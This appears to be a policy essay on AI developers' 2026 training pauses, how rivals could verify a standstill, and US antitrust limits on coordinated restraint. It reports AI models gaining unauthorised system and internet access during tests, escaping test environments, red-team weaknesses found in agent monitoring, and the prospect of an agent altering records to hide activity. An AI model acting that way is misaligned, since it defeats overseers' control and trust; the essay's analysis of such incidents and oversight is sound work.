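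On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, and models acquire much of their skill at long practical work this way. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and gathered evidence about how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

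OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, asked when it had begun and got no answer. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that the company also didn't say when it would return to its normal pace. A rival willing to match the pause would have learned of it too late.

OpenAI did add monitoring that continually uses computing power, which it estimated at about 20% of the amount used by the models being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause the monitored activity if they cannot dismiss an alarm as false within 30 minutes.

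Anthropic followed on 31 August. A month earlier it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described two pauses that followed:

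- It stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. Both had resumed by the end of August under stricter rules.
- It stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks on unreleased models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed, while some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software.

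Some of the more disruptive measures that Anthropic described came before those incidents. In April it had frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and withdrew those environments until they were fixed. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

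Those exit criteria are a small example of what a standstill needs, since the teams knew what would let them restart. But Anthropic set the criteria itself and judged whether they were met. The April freeze stopped changes to the training environments, but not necessarily training itself.

Political pressure may have contributed to the August announcements. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and on 10 August he threatened Senate action if companies did not slow down. OpenAI published its post eight days later, but it had introduced its first restrictions before his threat, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

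Observers disagreed about how much credit the companies deserved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Gizmodo also called the pauses a good place to start, but was more suspicious of Anthropic's statement that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable and effective way to coordinate. It considered the statement hedged language that let companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative.

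### Four statements and an accord in September

By early September OpenAI was publicly urging others to help slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported. On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four frontier developers endorsed a slowdown within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order, in US Eastern time:

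| Time | Who | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of that summer's calls for a slowdown. Three of the four statements were short posts about someone else's essay, and none of the four leaders promised the others a particular limit, start date or length of delay. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman held that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. He warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, and he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared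 standards. A company could adopt all three measures without delaying the training of its next model.

Late that night David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by backing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

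In September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and also paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Because OpenAI was responding to another security failure, this was not quite the kind of voluntary slowdown that Sacks had asked for.

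On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They endorsed "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but sets no penalty for ignoring it and assigns nobody to enforce it.

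Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its main achievement was that all the leading American developers, including Meta and xAI, signed the same document. It might also make outside auditors normal at companies that would not otherwise have invited them. It included no commitment to slow down, and on the day it was signed OpenAI presented a large range of new products at its annual developer conference.

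### Anthropic's delays in November

Two months later Anthropic came closer to meeting Sacks's challenge. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January so that it could better protect their weights and improve their alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

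Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models efficiently) to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This may slow capability research more than the delay does. A developer can use idle chips again the day a pause ends, but reassigned engineers contribute nothing to the next model until they are moved back.

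The same essay described Anthropic's pause in general releases and its limits on internal use, which some news reports confused with the training delay.

The 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research was an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei argues that even this short wait rules out the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

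The table lists the main pauses in training that the two companies announced in 2026.

| Announced | Developer | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no end date | The same |
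| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Incidents during cybersecurity tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model's unauthorised access to the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next generation, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

### Whether rivals matched the pauses or exploited them

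The August pauses probably overlapped. Anthropic's lasted several weeks after incidents it reported on 30 July, and OpenAI's two-week pause ended by 18 August. But each company was responding mainly to its own failures, and neither described its pause as conditional on the other's. Meta had also reported that its models escaped from test environments, but no comparable training pause by Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI is publicly known.

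In November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI responded to Anthropic within hours, publishing a proposal for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay. But by 5 December, no other frontier developer had publicly adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's or delayed a training run to match it.

Some safety practices spread from one company to another. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Other companies also influence Anthropic, since Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI began assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment in the summer of 2026. Altman's acceptance of embedded evaluators suggests that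 companies copy one another's safeguards.

This mechanism works for practices that attract staff or customers without much reducing a developer's lead. Giving an evaluator a desk in the building barely delays a model. A two-month training delay might also attract conscientious staff, but a rival that matched it would give up the chance to catch up while Anthropic waited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy works best for a developer in the lead, so it gives rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best practices on offer are woefully inadequate.

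Anthropic's experience before ChatGPT suggests that when one company delays a release, a competitor can benefit without knowing about the delay. Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he decided not to release an early version of Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. Futurism treats this story as part of Anthropic's mythology. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company in the world, while Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until March 2023.

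The 2026 pauses produced no such clear winner. In August, Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while others did not (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). A month later, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve. Anthropic did not visibly suffer either, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than a year earlier.

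This is weak evidence that nobody gained. Companies do not publish how far their unreleased models have progressed, and a few weeks of lost training might show up only in models released months later. The two companies that paused were also each other's closest competitors, and both were repairing their security during the same weeks, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone.

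### How much the pauses prove

Some supporters of a slowdown take the pauses as a sign that developers can hold back without serious harm to their business. A commentator who posts as Roon asked whether the August announcements were a success story for the July letter. Investors didn't seem to mind the pauses much. OpenAI's reported valuation was still above $1 trillion in late September, after its pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay itself, but they evidently did not regard it as a disaster.

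Sceptics can answer that the pauses were too short and too partial to test anything. OpenAI stopped one stage of training on some of its models for two weeks. Three weeks after announcing this, it published its Navier–Stokes result, which came from an unreleased model, so it had clearly not stopped using frontier models for research. Both companies also had practical reasons to pause after the July incidents, because continuing to train models in environments they might escape could have led to lawsuits, government intervention or another break-in. The pauses therefore do not show that either company would stop training for the public good when nothing had gone wrong.

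The November delay is harder to dismiss in this way, because Anthropic was not responding to an incident and said so before anyone forced it to. The delay is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will give up time for safety when nothing has just gone wrong. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, and the delay held back all its progress, it would lose nearly half its lead in six weeks. But Lifland estimates that such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which suggests that the true sacrifice is much smaller. Amodei can't easily claim both that the delay is a great sacrifice and that Anthropic's other research continues almost as before.

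It also matters whether Anthropic would have paused pretraining anyway. On the forum LessWrong, a reader responding to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for post-training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the original schedule and is willing to risk their career to reveal it.

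The charge of regulatory capture reflects similar doubts about motive. InfoQ quotes a commenter who accused Anthropic of using public alarm to obtain a federal charter like a bank's, and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its money ran out. Both companies would benefit from rules that slowed a fast-growing competitor, so their leaders have an interest in helping to write them. This is a good reason to examine the details of any law they propose, such as whether its costs fall on small developers who train nothing near the frontier.

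Developers' refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence that they don't want a slowdown. A developer that sincerely wanted every company to hold back could still refuse to go first, because in a prisoner's dilemma it would lose ground without stopping anyone else. Sacks's challenge therefore could not distinguish an insincere company from a sincere one that feared its rivals. Slowing down alone is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have no reason to burden itself first. Anthropic's six weeks are some evidence of this kind, though a company can also make a small sacrifice to gain influence over a law worth far more to it.

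Anthropic would reveal more about its intentions by making a commitment that names OpenAI or Google DeepMind than by pausing again on its own. For example, it could publish the start date of its next training run in advance and offer to postpone the run by three months if both rivals postponed theirs. The rivals could accept, refuse or ask for different terms, and any of those answers would be more informative than agreeing with an essay. No frontier developer had publicly made such an offer by 5 December.

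## Can developers check that the others have stopped?

Suppose Google DeepMind postponed a training run because OpenAI had promised to do the same. DeepMind would want to know that OpenAI was not training its model anyway. DeepMind's chances of finding out would depend mostly on which activity OpenAI had promised to stop.

### What each activity leaves behind

The table runs from the easiest activity to check to the hardest.

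| Activity | Trace | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | A product on sale | Anyone, the same day |
| Large training run | Thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, and a new set of weights | Many staff, the company's cloud provider, an inspector with access to job records |
| Internal deployment | Logs of staff requests to the model | The staff who use it, an inspector who can read the logs |
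| Smaller experiments | Short jobs among thousands of similar ones | A few researchers, an inspector with complete records |
| New ideas for training | Conversations, notes, a few lines of code | Whoever heard about them |

A large pretraining run is hard to hide from anyone on the site, because its chips start and stop together. Meta reported in 2024 that one data centre's power draw could jump by tens of megawatts while 16,000 chips trained a Llama model. Reinforcement learning is easier to hide because the model spends much of its time producing answers to practice tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

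The table lists internal deployment before smaller experiments because an inspector who knows a model exists can monitor who sends it requests, whereas a weekend experiment on a hundred chips has no such central point to monitor.

New research ideas may leave no trace for other developers to detect. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. If that continued through a one-year standstill, training a model to the same standard afterwards would take about 35% as much computing power. A standstill on experiments would slow this progress, but researchers could still come up with ideas. A company can also improve its products without training a model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that a better harness, the software around a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger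 one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Shavit's plan for monitoring chips

Much of the research on checking AI agreements builds on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit proposed a way to confirm that nobody had trained a large model against agreed rules:

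1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on, in a log that its owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for every hash they find.
3. Someone tracks the chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

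Sampling makes inspection practical for large runs. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips to train a forbidden model, an inspector who reads 300 randomly chosen logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one log from that run. If the secret run uses 0.1% of the chips, the inspector needs about 3,000 logs. A run on 5,000 chips is therefore much easier to detect than an experiment on 50.

No chip in wide use is known to keep such a log. Until one does, developers would have to rely on cruder evidence of each other's chip use.

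### Reports, bills and power meters

Developers could start sending an agreed outsider monthly reports on their computing use within weeks. Governments have already required similar reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. European Union law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10^25 operations.

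A developer's report gives the others a specific claim to test, though it doesn't detect a lie by itself. The claim could be checked against cloud providers' records. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents them from Microsoft and Oracle, so the providers' bills would show whether either company had left a large block of chips out of its report, but not what the chips were doing. Google runs its models on its own chips, so no outside provider has records of their use. Google would also have a conflict of interest in checking Anthropic's report, because the two compete.

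Power meters already exist and work continuously. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a secret run on 10,000 chips needs 15 to 20 megawatts. This would stand out at a small site, but it is at most 2% of the total at a site that draws a gigawatt. An inspector whose estimate of the power used for declared work was off by 5% would miss it.

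An observer outside a data centre can learn even less. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of the largest American data centres, and it estimates their power from the cooling equipment on the roofs. These methods would reveal a big new site months before it opened, so they are useful for checking an agreement not to build more capacity. But a data centre looks the same from above if it stops training models and switches to serving customers.

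### Chip records and repeated training

Some of the hardware for Shavit's first step exists. Nvidia's leading chips, starting with the H100 announced in 2022, can encrypt their work and issue a signed statement of the firmware they are running. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that lets data-centre operators confirm where their chips are. An inspector could not use either feature to find out which model a chip has trained. Moving to chips with a secure log would take several years, because designing a chip usually takes two or three and old chips stay in service after that. Google's and Amazon's own chips would need the log too.

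An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it, which needs no new chips. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. The inspector picks some of these intervals and, for each one, repeats the training from the saved copy with the declared data and settings. The inspector then compares the result with the next saved copy. The match won't be perfect, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the parties need to agree on how much difference to allow.

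Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies of a model during training and gives a false account of 5% of the intervals between them. Re-running 60 random intervals gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one false one and uses 6% of the original computing. If the original run took 50,000 chips and 60 days, a separate cluster of 2,000 chips would need 90 days to do this. Such slow detection makes cheating more tempting. Saving copies ten times as often would shorten the check to nine days but would require ten times the storage.

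Even a perfect match shows only that the developer described a declared run honestly. The developer could have carried out another run without declaring it, so inspectors also need to account for all the other chips.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared models and outputs came from the declared training and use, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so excellent checks on three tasks do little good if the fourth is easy to evade.

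The researchers identified more than 20 methods and grouped them into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | What it adds | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The fullest record of how chips were used | Partly built; serious security problems remain |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data to compare with declared work; some versions fit existing chips | Needs research, design and manufacture |
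| Power and other sensors, with re-running | A check that declared work adds up to the total | Sensors exist; the analysis needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of breach | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Ready |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the developer's consent | Already in use by states |

Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the problems the paper lists. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but it is unclear how much assurance. Baker and colleagues wrote the paper with governments in mind. Hidden data centres matter less among companies in one country, because suppliers, landlords and power companies would know about them. The main danger in that case is undeclared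 work at known sites.

The paper is also limited to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking anything smaller would be less accurate and more intrusive. Running 10,000 H100s for two months at 40% of their peak speed performs about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the number Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. That would be a small run for a frontier developer in 2026, and a great deal of valuable research needs less computation than that.

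The layers are also not fully independent, because whistleblowers, interviews and informants all fail if only a few loyal people know about a breach.

### Employees who report a breach

Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters cannot detect, such as a manager's instruction to label capability research as safety work. Whistleblowers also revealed that OpenAI had not kept its promise of computing power for its superintelligence team.

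The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is then 87% if 100 people know and 18% if 10 do. A large training run involves hundreds of engineers, but companies will need fewer people as AI agents take over more of the work. Whistleblowing may therefore work less well just as a standstill becomes more urgent.

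California already protects some of these employees. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a secret pretraining run might not qualify. Breaking a promise to a rival is also not a violation in itself. But the Act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so if a developer wrote a standstill into its framework, the protected staff could probably report a breach.

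The parties could add private protections by waiving confidentiality agreements for reports to a named inspector and paying the legal costs of anyone who reports in good faith. These protections could be ready in weeks. They would not stop colleagues from shunning the person who spoke up, which is a serious deterrent in a field with so few top employers.

### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

An evaluator who works inside a company could notice a violation without waiting for a leak. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also could not catch a breach of a training limit when it happens, because there would be no finished model to test yet.

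In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, which he called "the key step for *verifiability*". They would confirm that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.

Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, but by early December the two companies had gone different distances.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
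| Evaluators | METR, Accenture and SecureBio | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Start | METR's team announced 15 October | Agreements announced 16 November |
| Access | For METR, similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to the scope of each project |
| Length | Promised as ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, however, and it decides what falls into those categories. These terms are better than those for METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026).

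OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will investigate whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither assignment includes checking what OpenAI trains or how it divides its computing power.

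Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment. On 4 December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had at least insisted on the right to explain such limits publicly, so outsiders can judge how much weight to give its findings.

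Short visits can still reveal a lot. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. Such weaknesses matter for a standstill because inspectors would rely on the company's internal records, which a capable agent might alter without human help to hide its activity.

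All of this took considerable money and time to arrange. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It also says that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December.

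### How bank examiners differ

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have a legal right to examine all of a national bank's affairs and can question its staff under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find something wrong, the regulator can fine the bank, order it to stop the practice, or remove its executives.

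METR has none of these powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and works there only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that the need for good relations with developers affected how METR designed that project. For example, METR let developers withdraw without public notice. Accenture is in a more awkward position still, because it has a large business helping clients use Claude.

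Gyges is right about authority, but goes too far in treating closeness as proof that METR won't criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. A rival would learn something from an evaluator willing to write that, but couldn't count on the evaluator keeping its access after a harsher review. Amodei's November proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would address this and make the comparison with banks more accurate.

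Even bank examiners can miss problems or fail to get them fixed. Dozens of examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, and a Senate inquiry later found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings but had not forced the bank to act on them in time. Developers would need to agree in advance what happens, and how soon, when an evaluator reports a problem.

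### Proving restraint without giving away secrets

If a developer opens its records to inspection, a list of training jobs could show rivals how it builds its models, and the test scores of an unreleased model would show how far ahead the developer is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing and training information among the things the company can't share publicly, but a rival would need that information to confirm a standstill.

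METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is for developers to check on each other. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that evidence had been cut and whether its conclusions depended on it. OpenAI could learn METR's conclusions from the report but could not examine the reasons for them. METR also considered much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations.

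A third party then has to keep the developers' secrets, and each developer has to trust its judgement and security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames, known only to the researchers directly involved. It also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing the industry has to a shared auditor but also means that a thief could learn both companies' secrets from it.

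The third party can limit what it reveals by answering only a narrow question. For a standstill, METR might confirm that neither company ran a pretraining job above an agreed size between two dates, and it would not need to disclose how many chips either owned or how good their models were. It should report on all the parties on the same day, whatever it has found, because a separate announcement that one company had reached a capability threshold would tell the others which company was ahead. As in the earlier model of a race with known capabilities, news that a rival is close can make a developer cut corners.

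Computers could do part of this checking. Arms control researchers have built devices that measure a nuclear warhead and display only a green or red light, so an inspector learns whether the warhead is genuine but nothing about its design. An AI version could be a small cluster that both sides had inspected and sealed. The developer would load its encrypted transcript, and the cluster would re-run a sample and output only "match" or "no match". Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done. The hard part is convincing each side that the other has not tampered with the hardware or the code.

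Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical alternative. They establish that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, but they are still far too slow for checking frontier training. In one 2024 system, proving that a single training step had been done correctly took 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train for a very large number of steps.

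### Which agreements American developers could check now

Developers wouldn't need inspectors to check that rivals kept to a joint release date, because any developer would notice an early launch within hours. An advance notice rule like the one described earlier would need only an evaluator with access to each company's list of finished models.

Developers could probably also check an agreement to postpone large pretraining runs for a few months. An evaluator at each company would compare job schedules, cloud bills and power records, and interview the engineers who would have to run any secret job. A breach involving tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide from all of these checks for more than a few weeks. Anthropic's delay until January would be a good trial, because METR is already on site. The checks would have to cover every party, though, and OpenAI's current projects would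 need a wider scope before its evaluators could do their part.

Waiting periods and caps on computing power are only partly checkable. An evaluator could read a new model's request logs and notice if hundreds of researchers were using it too early, but could easily miss five people working on a copy. If capability research were capped at 15% of computing power, job records might expose a company using 25%. They would not settle a dispute with a company that reported 15% and used 17%, because labelling the jobs is a matter of judgement.

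All of this assumes that the companies mostly intend to comply. METR acknowledged in 2025 that a developer could have gamed the review methods it used at the time, and it has had employee-like access at one company for less than two months. The present checks may be enough for developers in a stag hunt, who want reassurance that the others are holding back. But developers in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat if they could, and the checks are too weak to catch anything smaller than a large training run.

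No one can check a standstill on all capability research today, because it would have to cover small experiments and new ideas. These ideas also make the limits that inspectors can check less effective over time. If every eight months better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given capability, a cap meant to hold capability steady has to halve every eight months too. The developers who know the true rate have a strong incentive to understate it.

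## Antitrust law and restraint required by government

American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of its most serious offences, and a good motive is usually no defence. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to postpone their next training runs and let METR check both of them, their lawyers might advise them not to sign an agreement. Four leading developers already face a lawsuit over their public support for a slowdown.

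### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means a court will condemn them without asking why the parties made them.

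An output restriction limits what competitors produce, develop or offer for sale. A promise not to train or release a model closely fits this description. Customers would wait longer for better models, and each developer would have less reason to cut prices because no rival would be about to release a better one. The US government has challenged agreements to delay technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether the alleged agreement was illegal per se.

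In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a limit on how many football games American colleges could show on television. Courts ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry, under the per se rule. The Court instead applied the rule of reason because college teams can't play one another without some shared rules, but the NCAA, which runs college sports, still lost. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so they have a weaker claim to this exception. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) also infers from the case that courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience of. This second exception might help developers more, because a monitored pause in AI development would be new to the courts.

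*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer who says that competition makes AI dangerous is making much the same argument.

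Both government agencies and private parties can enforce Section 1. The Justice Department can prosecute companies and their executives, though it normally reserves criminal charges for clear-cut cartels. Executives face up to ten years in prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring civil cases, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If one agency promised not to act, the other agencies and customers could still sue.

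### Four kinds of restraint

A developer that pauses on its own does not violate Section 1, which requires an agreement. Rivals may also pause at the same time after watching one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to pause in August, when both were repairing security failures.

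Plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss under *Twombly* if they show that the companies' behaviour made sense only as part of an agreement. If a company has said that stopping alone is pointless, and then stops at the same time as its rivals, a court has some reason to suspect one. Conditional commitments are riskier still. Suppose Anthropic publicly offered to postpone a training run if OpenAI and Google DeepMind postponed theirs, and both then did so. A court could treat this as an agreement even without a signed document.

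The FTC has also acted against offers that no rival was shown to have accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to propose an end to a price war. The risk of such action may help explain why no frontier developer has publicly made its rivals a specific offer.

Sharing test results is safer because courts usually judge exchanges of information by the rule of reason, but the risk depends on what the companies share. If Google told OpenAI about a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards, both could protect their customers and keep competing. If Google disclosed an unreleased model's scores and planned release date, OpenAI could time its own release accordingly, and a court might infer that the two were coordinating.

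Separate contracts with a common auditor are harder to classify. Formally, each developer has agreed only with the auditor. But if OpenAI has to stop when an Anthropic model fails a test, one company's result reduces the other's output, and Felstead thinks this may function as a coordinated restraint. Courts have sometimes found a conspiracy in such contracts when each company knew that its rivals were signing too and that the plan depended on them. An independent auditor whose tests left no room for discretion would strengthen the case for the rule of reason. The legally safest contract would stop only the developer whose own model had failed, but its rivals could then overtake it, which coordinated pausing is meant to prevent.

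A formal mutual pause is the arrangement most exposed to an antitrust challenge. If a court treated it as a plain output restriction, evidence about safety would be irrelevant. If the court instead applied the rule of reason, the developers would still have to show some benefit to competition, for instance that customers would not buy AI unless they trusted it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. This is a good argument for a new law, but it is hard to fit into the existing test after *Professional Engineers*.

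### Why an enforceable pause is easier to prosecute

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work are also the ones that would help to prove an illegal agreement.

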